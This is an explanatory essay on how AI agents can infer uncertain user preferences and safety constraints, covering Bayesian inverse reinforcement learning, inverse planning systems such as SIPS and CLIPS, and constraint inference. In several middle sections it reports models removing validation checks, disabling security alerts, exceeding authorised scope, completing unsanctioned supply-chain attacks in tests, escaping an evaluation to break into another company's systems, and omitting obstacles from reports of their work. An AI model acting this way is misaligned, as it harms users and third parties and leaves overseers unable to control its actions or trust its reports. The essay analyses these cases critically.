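# Acting on uncertain human preferences under safety constraints that hold with high probability

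## What it means to state a goal as uncertain preferences plus a safety limit

An AI agent is a program that acts on a person's behalf, for example by moving files, sending messages or running code. People seldom tell it everything that matters. A request such as "clean up my disk" doesn't say which files are important, and most users couldn't list them all. In one proposal, the agent keeps a probability distribution over what the user might want. It discards any plan whose chance of breaking a stated safety limit exceeds a fixed cap, then looks for the remaining plan that does best on average across that distribution.

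A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions, and the agent tries to make the total score high. In the simplest arrangement, a developer writes the reward function by hand and the agent searches for the policy with the highest total score. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, says that designing good reward functions by hand is error-prone, even for domain experts. People find it much easier to give feedback, by demonstrating a task or by picking the better of two attempts. But feedback is ambiguous and noisy, so Brown wants the system to track how unsure it still is about what the person meant.

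Keeping track means holding probabilities and revising them. The *prior* is the distribution over hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the *posterior* is the distribution after the agent has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is one hypothesis about what the user wants, $D$ is the evidence, and $P(D \mid \theta)$ is how likely that evidence would be if $\theta$ were true.

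Tan's *Research Statement* gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and asks an assistant for "the forks and knives". Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. The table might be for two, three or four people, with a prior of one third each. A person setting for three would put out three plates and then ask for cutlery with probability 0.9. A person setting for four would do so with probability 0.1, having paused halfway, and a person setting for two never would. The posterior is then 0.9 for three diners and 0.1 for four. If the person asks before touching any plates, the request is equally likely under all three hypotheses, so the posterior equals the prior. Tan wants an assistant to be unsure in that situation and to be able to ask.

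### The general form

A *safety constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet whatever it would gain by breaking it. Put together with the posterior, it gives

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P(\theta \mid D)}\big[V_\theta(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(C \text{ holds under } \pi \mid D\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

In words: look only at policies $\pi$ under which the constraint $C$ holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and among those take the one with the highest value, averaged over the posterior. $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward to expect from $\pi$ if $\theta$ is the truth about the user. The number $\varepsilon$ is the permitted chance of violation, perhaps 0.05 or 0.001. The usual name for a requirement of this shape is a *chance constraint*. (Estimating the probability for a real plan is a planning problem in its own right.)

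The constraint is useful because expected value counts bad outcomes against a plan but still lets good outcomes outweigh them. Suppose a plan is worth 100 points if the agent has read the user correctly, which has probability 0.9, and −200 if it hasn't. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, so this plan beats one that earns 60 under every reading. If the bad case also breaks the constraint, a cap of 0.05 on the probability of breaking it rules the plan out, and the agent settles for 60.

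Raising the penalty from 200 to more than 300 would make the average alone favor the dull plan, but only at these stakes. If the upside rises from 100 to 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 8,400. Whoever sets the penalty must therefore foresee every gain that might outweigh it, which brings back the problem of designing a reward. The 5% cap doesn't have to change as the upside grows.

The cap treats all violations alike, regardless of size, so losing one holiday photo counts the same as losing ten years of them if both fall under "deleted something the user wanted kept". Someone also has to choose $\varepsilon$, and zero is rarely usable because almost every action carries some chance of harm. Sometimes no useful plan meets the cap, and then the agent needs a fallback such as doing nothing.

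The constraint can come from a developer ("never touch the operating system's files") or depend on the user ("delete nothing this person wants kept"). Besides inferring goals, Brown's lab has worked on Bayesian methods for learning safety constraints from demonstrations and preferences. When the constraint depends on the user, beliefs about the user enter the formula twice, in the average and in the cap. The same model of the user then serves both purposes, but if it is wrong, it damages both the goal and the safeguard.

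### With high probability over what?

"The constraint holds with high probability" can mean at least three different guarantees, depending on what the probability ranges over.

- What the user wants: an assistant with instructions to cancel "Friday's meeting" may put 97% on one of two meetings, and the other 3% is the chance that the user meant the other one.
- How the world turns out: an assistant that knows exactly which folder to preserve may copy it to an external drive that fails in one transfer out of 200.
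- Which data the developers trained the system on: a developer fits an assistant to the recorded choices of 2,000 randomly drawn users and proves that, for 95% of such draws, the resulting assistant will keep its violation rate with new users under 1%.

The guarantee about training data has a different shape from the constraint in the general form, because it carries two numbers:

$$P_S\big(\mathrm{viol}(\pi_S) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

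$S$ is the training sample, $\pi_S$ is the policy learned from it, and $\mathrm{viol}(\pi_S)$ is how often that policy breaks the safety limit in use. $\varepsilon$ is the highest violation rate allowed, and $\delta$ bounds the probability that an unlucky sample produces a policy that exceeds it. A claim of "95% safe" could therefore mean $\varepsilon = 0.05$ or $\delta = 0.05$.

The difference matters a good deal once many people use the same system. Suppose 1,000 users each make one request, and the safety limit must hold with 95% probability. If that probability concerns what each user wants, and the posteriors are accurate, up to about 50 users lose something they cared about. If it concerns how the world turns out, the count is the same, but the losses are distributed differently over repeated use. An assistant that misread someone on Monday will probably misread them again on Tuesday,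 whereas a drive that failed on Monday may well work by then. If the probability concerns the training data, all 1,000 users share a single draw, so there is a 95% chance that the promised violation rate applies to all users and a 5% chance that the proof gives no assurance for any of them.

The remedies also differ. Asking the user can settle which meeting to cancel but can't fix a flaky drive. More training data shrinks $\delta$ but may not clarify one person's ambiguous sentence. Even within the general form, a 4% risk could mean that the plan is certain to break the limit under one reading of the user that has probability 0.04, or that it breaks the limit 4% of the time under every reading. Both count the same toward the cap, but asking the user would help only in the first case.

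Researchers don't always specify what the probability in a published claim is taken over. Brown says his lab built the first system that can determine, "with high confidence", when it has seen enough demonstrations of a task to have learned it. He doesn't specify there whether the confidence is over the person's true reward function or over the demonstrations the system happened to receive.

### Two failures the form is meant to prevent

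*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward function as written and what its author wanted. If a disk-cleaning assistant earns one point per gigabyte freed, the top-scoring policy is to wipe the disk. Developers would catch that error, but less obvious ones get through. Learning the reward from people doesn't remove the problem, and Brown uses "reward hacking" for cases where a *learned* reward function leads to misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company's audits of its own models found instances of models removing validation checks that blocked their progress. A reward that counted finished tasks and ignored how they were finished would favour this behaviour, though OpenAI doesn't trace it to any reward function.

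*Overconfident goal inference* means giving one reading of the user's goal more probability than the evidence warrants. OpenAI discloses an apparent example in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

The general form addresses each failure in principle. To handle misspecification, the agent can treat the written reward as evidence about what the person wanted, alongside other hypotheses, and the safety limit applies however high a plan scores. To handle overconfidence, the posterior gives some probability to rival readings. In the Slack case, the narrow reading (don't message my colleagues) would have kept some weight, and a limit on switching off security alerts would have applied under either reading. Neither answer is complete. Averaging over hypotheses about the reward can't recover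 something they all leave out.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to work beyond the scope of authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* that the model sometimes tried to use external tools or services even where that could be unsafe. The model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying inside the permitted scope. In the general form, persistence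 raises the expected value and scope is the constraint.

Uncertainty about users' preferences is one possible cause of the regression. The agent may not have known what the user allowed and assumed it had more permission than it did. No public account of the case establishes this, and Digital Trends notes that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause when it shelved the model.

Some evidence supports a different explanation, though it comes from the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that model in simulated cybersecurity scenarios before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes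 the model's reasoning identified an action as out of scope, but the model took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A better posterior wouldn't fix this, because the model had already identified the limit correctly and the limit didn't constrain what it did. The "not explicitly forbidden" cases are less clear, since treating silence as permission is a kind of overconfident inference. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the behaviour, so they can't settle what went wrong in GPT-6.1.

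OpenAI's own scope test had given the opposite result. The company built it after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The test checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The newer model therefore looks far safer than Sol on OpenAI's test and more than four times worse on AISI's. A violation rate applies only to the situations in which it was measured, so a claim that a model stays in scope with probability $1-\varepsilon$ means little without a description of those situations.

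Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, as saying that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If that's right, the part of September's complaint about honest reporting still applies to the new models. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, a limit that doesn't require estimating what anyone wants.

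### An assistant and a full laptop

In a smaller example, a user tells an assistant to free at least 40 GB on a laptop without deleting anything the user wants kept. The assistant finds four candidates for deletion.

| Item | Size | Why the user might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Caches | 15 GB | Programs may be slow until they rebuild them |
| Old builds | 20 GB | A past version of some software may survive only here |
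| Videos | 30 GB | They could be family recordings or forgotten downloads |
| A folder called backup-old | 60 GB | It could be a stale duplicate or the only copy |

The user wants to keep at least one of these four items but hasn't said which, so there are 15 possible keep-lists. Each list is a hypothesis $\theta$. A plan is a choice of which items to delete, so there are 16 plans, including the one that deletes nothing. The constraint $C$ is that the plan deletes no item on the true keep-list.

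Eleven of the 16 plans meet the target of freeing at least 40 GB. Caches and old builds together take up only 35 GB, so each of those eleven plans also deletes the videos or backup-old. If none of the eleven stays within the cap, the limit takes precedence and the assistant can't meet the target by deletion alone. To check this, the assistant needs a probability for each of the 15 lists. So far it has one sentence of instruction, four names and any traces the user has left on the machine.

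## Inferring a probability distribution over the user's goal

To use Bayes' rule, the agent needs a value for $P(D \mid \theta)$, called the *likelihood*. A bad likelihood is worse than a crude prior. Evidence tends to correct a crude prior, but an agent with a bad likelihood draws wrong conclusions from good evidence and can grow more certain of them as more evidence comes in. Most research on inferring goals therefore studies how people choose, act and talk.

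*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a given reward to behaviour.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Early algorithms for inferring goals from behaviour returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) objected in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify one. For example, an expert might keep steering back to the same state, where their usual action leads back to that state 40% of the time and to each of two other states 30% of the time. The expert may like the state they steer towards, or they may go there to reach one of the other two. All three explanations are reasonable, so Ramachandran and Amir compute a probability distribution over reward functions.

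The setting is a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe a world by its states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state. From $R$ one can compute $Q^*(s,a,R)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

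The prior $P(R)$ can be uniform if the observer knows nothing about the rewards. If most states are probably neutral, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero fits better. For tasks with a few valuable end states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range. In simulated adventure games, they used a prior in which the rewards of neighbouring states depend on each other, and it performed clearly better than the uninformed priors.

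Next comes the choice model:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

The better an action is under $R$, the more likely the person is to take it, but worse actions still have some probability. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ (α in Ramachandran and Amir) sets how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At $\beta = 0$, every action is equally likely. If one action is worth a point more than another, $\beta = 1$ makes it 2.7 times as likely, and $\beta = 3$ makes it 20 times as likely.

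To combine many observations, the method assumes that the expert is pursuing reward, not exploring, and that their policy doesn't change over time. The probabilities of the separate choices then multiply:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Ramachandran and Amir combine all the denominators into one constant, although the denominators depend on $R$. With this shortcut, adding a point to every state's reward gives the reward function a higher score, even though the predicted behaviour stays the same. Later versions of the model, including those used in the systems described below, write out the sum in each denominator.

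There are too many reward functions to list, so the last step is to draw samples from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function on a fine grid and finds the best policy for it. It then picks a neighbouring reward function at random and moves there if the neighbour has a higher posterior probability. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, so it moves to a neighbour half as probable half the time. Over a long walk, it spends time at each reward function in proportion to that function's posterior probability. Because each step uses only a ratio, the algorithm doesn't need to compute the posterior's normalising constant. Neighbouring reward functions usually call for nearly the same behaviour, so it can also adjust the old policy instead of planning from scratch.

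In tests on random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies with much less error than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, which returns a single reward function. The experts were simulated, and their mistakes came from incomplete learning or short lookahead. The experiment therefore shows that the inference works with imperfect experts, but not that the exponential formula describes people.

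### Learning from comparisons

Brown's point that people find it easier to compare two attempts than to write a reward needs no new machinery. Let the available "actions" be two proposals, A and B, and let the user pick one. The choice model becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V_\theta(A) - V_\theta(B))}}$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model* of paired comparisons. The probability that the user picks one option over the other depends only on the difference in their values, and when the values are equal, the user is equally likely to pick either.

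Suppose the laptop assistant shows two previews. Preview A deletes the old builds and the videos, preview B deletes backup-old, and the user picks A. Say A is worth two points more than B to someone who cares about backup-old, and two points less to someone who cares about the videos. With $\beta = 1$, the first person would pick A with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. The choice therefore multiplies the odds that the user cares about backup-old rather than the videos by 7.4.

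Each further comparison multiplies the odds again, which assumes that each answer is new evidence. If the assistant showed the user the same two previews three times and got the same answer each time, the formula would give odds of about 400 to 1. The assistant would then be badly overconfident, because the user would have only repeated one opinion.

### Two goals and one sentence

A sentence is a choice too, since the user could have said something else. Take two goals for the laptop, "reach 40 GB" and "free as much as possible", with a prior of 0.5 each. The user can say "at least 40 GB" or "clear what you can". Someone with the first goal says "at least 40 GB" with probability 0.8, and someone with the second says it with probability 0.2. After hearing it, the assistant computes

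$$P(\text{reach 40 GB} \mid \text{“at least 40 GB”}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

The 0.8 depends on $\beta$. A person with the first goal prefers the fitting sentence by odds of 4 to 1, and in the choice model those odds equal $e^{\beta \Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is how much better the sentence serves them. Doubling $\beta$ raises the odds to $e^{2\beta\Delta} = 4^2 = 16$ to 1 and the posterior to 16/17, or about 0.94, although the user has said the same words.

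Doubling $\beta$ squares the odds on the goal because the example is symmetrical. If people who want as much space as possible had no preference between the two sentences, the likelihoods would be 0.8 and 0.5, and the posterior would be 0.62. Doubling $\beta$ would then raise the posterior only to 0.65.

This dependence on $\beta$ affects safety once the probability of deleting too much is capped. Suppose the user had said "clear what you can". The probability that they only wanted 40 GB cleared, and would be annoyed to lose more, is then 0.20 with the original $\beta$ and 0.06 with the doubled one. A 10% cap would forbid the larger clean-up with the original $\beta$ and permit it with the doubled one, even though the assistant knows the same things about the user in both cases.

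Researchers can fit $\beta$ to data when they know what people wanted. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), about systems that help a person steer, takes its value of 10 from 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. That number doesn't carry over to laptops, because $\beta$ is measured per unit of value and those units differ between tasks. An assistant unsure which of the two values of $\beta$ is right can average over both, which here gives a posterior of 0.87.

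Actions enter in the same way. Suppose that before typing, the user deleted a few downloads and checked the free-space meter each time, which is twice as likely under "reach 40 GB". The odds go from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and the posterior from 0.80 to 0.89. (The keep-lists need an inference of their own, since someone can want exactly 40 GB and still care about every video.)

I invented none of the difficulty here by choosing easy numbers: someone has to supply the 0.8.

 

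### Modelling the person as a limited planner

For actions, the exponential choice model has two weaknesses. First, it requires a lot of computation, because finding $Q^*$ means working out optimal behaviour for every candidate goal. Second, it assumes that people make mistakes at random and independently at each step, so it accounts only for what *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) calls "non-systematic deviations from optimality". People often make systematic mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead, such as walking confidently to the wrong door.

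In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) account for planning mistakes by modeling the person as someone who explores possible plans until a limited, randomly drawn search budget runs out, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. Inferring goals by simulating a person's planning is called *inverse planning*.

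The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a guess at the person's current plan. When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out. It then raises the weight of hypotheses that fit the observation, drops the weakest, and can bring back a discarded goal if it looks likely again. This reduces computation because SIPS never plans much further ahead than the person is assumed to have planned.

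One test world is a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. In one run, a player who wants the blue gem doesn't notice that they need two more keys, uses their only key on the nearest door, and gets stuck. SIPS still infers that the blue gem is the goal, because a short-sighted planner who wanted it would make the same mistake.

After three quarters of each path through the maze, SIPS ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. A Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning baseline did so 33% of the time, which is chance with three gems, because its planning step hadn't converged. SIPS averaged 0.86 seconds per step and the baseline 154. In a taxi world with only 125 states, the baseline was faster and was right 92% of the time, against 67% for SIPS. When the baseline was given the observed paths in advance, which no live assistant could have, it also ranked the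 true goal first more often than SIPS late in every task. The main advantage of SIPS is therefore that it makes inference practical in worlds too big to solve.

Most of the test paths came from the same planner model that SIPS assumes, which favors SIPS. On paths from five people, it still ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a word-spelling task. Its running estimates also matched those of eight human observers more closely than the baseline's did (a correlation of 0.89 versus 0.51).

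With three gems, the list of hypotheses is short. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents *open-ended* SIPS, which lets the list grow as evidence arrives. In its task, a person stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word, which could be any of 145 to 807 English words depending on the blocks. The system proposes words that complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to reject those that don't explain the person's actions. For example, "ink" suggests "pink", but if the person then puts a T on top of the unused P, the system rejects "pink", because someone spelling that word would not cover a letter they still needed.

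Across 16 scenarios and 100 participants, the system's guesses overlapped with people's by 0.33 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical. Exact inference over every word scored 0.31, and groups of people overlapped with one another by 0.44. The system gave the true word an average probability under 0.2, which is low, though exact inference was similarly accurate.

### CLIPS: adding instructions

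To use a sentence as evidence, the agent needs the probability that someone with a given plan would say it. Nobody can write down these probabilities by hand for all of English. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model only to estimate them.

For each candidate goal, CLIPS uses a conventional planner to compute a joint policy for the person and the assistant. It picks a few salient upcoming actions and turns them into a short formal command, such as one telling the assistant to hand over a particular key. A language model, given a few examples of commands paired with English sentences, supplies the probability of the person's sentence given that command. CLIPS adds up these probabilities over all commands the plan could have produced, multiplies the sum by the likelihood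 of the person's actions, and applies Bayes' rule. It then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost under the resulting posterior over goals.

CLIPS updates its distribution over goals based on what the person does and leaves out its own actions. This matters for any assistant that acts while it infers, because an assistant that had so far stood still could otherwise treat its own inaction as a sign that the person didn't need help. A laptop assistant could make the same mistake by deleting the caches and then treating their absence as evidence that the user wanted them gone.

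The experiments used 30 problems in a two-player version of the maze, with four possible gems, and 25 household problems in a simulator called VirtualHome, with 6 to 12 possible goals. In each problem, the person acts and gives an ambiguous instruction, such as asking for "the red key" when there are three red keys, and the assistant has to infer the person's goal. A hundred people judged the maze problems, and each problem received 50 ratings.

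| Maze problems | Probability on the true goal | Correlation with raters' goal judgments |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – |

Random guessing among four gems would score 0.25, so GPT-4V, then OpenAI's model for images and text, did only slightly better than chance. In VirtualHome, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63 when it used both instructions and actions, compared with 0.37 from instructions alone and 0.25 from actions alone. This gain from combining the two is the most convincing part of the result, because those comparisons hold everything else fixed.

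The comparison with GPT-4V is less even because CLIPS had an exact symbolic map of the maze, whereas GPT-4V had the rules and a picture of the final frame. GPT-4V's score therefore reflects trouble reading the picture as well as trouble inferring the goal. The result is also from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### What newer models can do

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test. Its system, LIRAS, uses a small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the symbolic description of the world that earlier researchers had written by hand. An extension of SIPS then does the inference. The test used 30 two-player mazes of the same family, though not the same problems. OpenAI's o3, asked directly for its estimates, reached a correlation of 0.81 with human judgments. LIRAS reached 0.78, a difference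 well within the margin of error, and GPT-4o reached 0.36.

So the gap that CLIPS showed had closed on this kind of puzzle within about a year, but it remained elsewhere. When the instructions said that one key could open every door of its colour, o3 dropped to 0.52 and LIRAS stayed at 0.75. In an older task, where observers watch an astronaut cross difficult ground and infer how much the astronaut values each package, o3 scored 0.33 and LIRAS 0.87. Ying and colleagues also had Gemini write the symbolic model and then answer the question directly, without the inference engine. Its correlation on the two-player mazes was 0.53, so the explicit calculation accounts for much of LIRAS's performance, at least with a small model.

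In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) asked four models to assign probabilities to about 14 candidate goals after seeing part of a plan. They compared the models with a non-neural method that counts *landmarks*, steps that any plan for a given goal must include, and favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already seen.

| Method | Correct with 10% of actions seen | Correct with all actions seen |
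|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for the top score, which favors models that hedge. With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS named about five goals on average. GPT-4o was no more accurate with the full plan than with a tenth of it, which suggests it relied on its prior expectations. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, improved as it saw more of the plan but still missed a fifth of the goals even with the full plan. A small open model did better, perhaps partly because the answer format required the scores before any explanation. Gusmão and colleagues list overconfidence on sparse evidence among the failures the models share, and an assistant inferring a goal from one sentence normally has sparse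 evidence.

Part of the original case for CLIPS has weakened. Tan kept the language model out of the planning because such models planned unreliably. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the latest models were competitive with the best conventional planners on newly created tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed competitive even when all meaningful names were removed.

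CLIPS needs someone to list the possible goals in advance, which *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies as a general limit of Bayesian approaches with open-ended instructions. Newer systems use language models for more of the inference. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes the hypotheses and inverse planning weighs them. This helped small models most. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot system uses a language model to predict what the person would do under each goal and compare that with what they did. *MindZero* (2026) goes furthest, training a model to output hypotheses and their probabilities directly.

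A correct top guess does not show that those probabilities can be trusted. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), which studies models trained to imitate a Bayesian flight-booking assistant, separates the option a model recommends from its beliefs about the user's preferences. A model can recommend the right flight even when those beliefs are badly wrong. A 5% cap depends on the accuracy of the beliefs, and neither correlation with human raters nor the number of correct top guesses shows that events given a 5% probability happen 5% of the time.

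### What the distribution adds, and what it costs

Suppose three readings of a request have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a plan that suits the most likely reading is unacceptable under the other two. An agent that acts only on its best guess will carry out the plan and be wrong 60% of the time. Ramachandran and Amir make the same point about reward functions, noting that when the posterior has several peaks, the highest peak represents it poorly. CLIPS shows the benefit of keeping the whole distribution. When a player in a maze asks for "the red door" and there are two, CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, which helps whichever gem the player wants.

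But an agent that cares only about the average result doesn't need the whole distribution. For a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the rewards, so the average value over the posterior equals the value under the average reward function:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^\pi(R)\big] = V^\pi\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big)$$

Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the best policy for the mean reward is also the best policy under uncertainty, provided the agent learns nothing further along the way. In the general form, the objective therefore needs only the mean. Checking the cap also requires the spread, because the mean doesn't show the chance of a violation, which was 10% for the earlier plan with a mean of 70 points. Deciding whether a question is worth asking requires the spread too.

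Computing the full distribution by exact inverse planning takes an amount of computation proportional to the number of goals, times the planning budget, times the number of observed steps. This is manageable for four gems, and CLIPS enumerates every goal. But the number of possible keep-lists roughly doubles with each item: four items give 15 lists, ten give 1,023, and thirty give more than a billion. Sampling avoids the enumeration, and samplers are getting faster. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that scales better than PolicyWalk and has much simpler steps. Tan reports that open-ended SIPS needs as little as 0.08 seconds per action with hundreds of possible goals.

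Sampling methods save computation by neglecting unlikely hypotheses, which is a problem when the purpose is to bound a small risk. Open-ended SIPS matched people best when it tracked two hypotheses at a time, too few to represent a 1% chance of anything. If a hypothesis about the user has probability 0.01, there is a 37% chance that even 100 independent samples from the posterior will all miss it. Estimating that probability to within half a percentage point takes about 1,600 independent samples, and more with a method like PolicyWalk, where each sample is a small step from the last.

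## Inferring the limits the user would want respected

The assistant can learn almost nothing about which folders a user would hate to lose from knowing whether they want exactly 40 GB or as much space as possible. It needs other evidence, and a separate family of methods for using that evidence. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* means inferring safety constraints from the behaviour of people who respect them.

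### Why prohibitions get their own inference

Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle represent a prohibition by giving the forbidden state a very low reward. A practical objection is that a reward function learned from someone's drive to work mixes up their destination with what they consider dangerous, and only the second is useful for a drive to the airport. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues for learning only the safety part of expert behaviour, so that it can be reused in new tasks. Malik, Anwar and colleagues, in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that the constraints their method learned carried over to new agents.

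*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a mathematical objection to representing limits as penalties in a reward function. The paper uses an *expected-cost constraint*, which keeps the average cost below a threshold but does not directly restrict rare large costs. Suppose a delivery firm lets its drivers use a weak bridge on at most half their trips. One driver gains 1 point from each crossing and another gains 10, so both cross as often as the limit allows, on exactly half their trips. A reward function without the limit can explain this only if the penalty for crossing exactly cancels the gain, because otherwise a driver would cross always or never. The penalty must be 1 for the first driver and 10 for the second, so no shared penalty fits both. Even with the right penalty, a driver does equally well by crossing on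 every trip, which breaks the firm's limit.

Lindner and colleagues prove that both problems can occur in general. An absolute ban is easier to express as a penalty, as long as the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain.

### Shortcuts that nobody takes

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of the world, a known reward function and a set of demonstrations. They look for the prohibitions that best explain why the demonstrators didn't behave as the reward alone would predict. Their model of the demonstrator is the exponential choice model again, applied to whole paths:

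$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \quad \text{if path } \xi \text{ respects } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the path, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over every path that $C$ allows. Forbidding something that no demonstrator did leaves the numerators alone and shrinks $Z$, so it makes the demonstrations more probable. If the newly forbidden paths had probability $p_C$ before the ban, then $N$ independent demonstrations become more likely by a factor of

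$$\frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid \text{no ban})} = \frac{1}{(1-p_C)^N}$$

The best single ban is therefore the one that removes the most probable paths without removing any that someone took.

Suppose three routes lead to a town. People free to use any of them would take the shortcut with probability 0.60, the main road with probability 0.38 and a long detour with probability 0.02. Ten people make the trip, and all take the main road. Compared with no ban, this is about 9,500 times as likely if the shortcut is banned, but only 1.2 times as likely if only the detour is banned, because few people would have taken the detour anyway.

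If the algorithm can combine bans freely, the best explanation of the observed paths is always that everything nobody did is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only bans on a single state, action or feature of the environment. They add bans one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when another ban would barely improve the match between predicted and observed paths. This greedy procedure removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same number of bans would remove.

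They tested it on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations of getting from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The bans it inferred were all real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move nobody heading for that corner would make even if it were allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the reward function came from earlier walks across the empty floor. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares, and it also marked three empty squares. A looser stopping rule might have caught the missing squares but marked more empty ones.

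The method requires a known reward and demonstrations that all respect the rule, and its mathematics is exact only when actions have certain outcomes. If even one walker steps on the flower bed, the method cannot learn "keep off the flower bed". *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the approach to settings where actions have uncertain outcomes. In its test, again with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found several true constraints and then added a false one at the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited. The true constraints it had not yet found lay outside that area.

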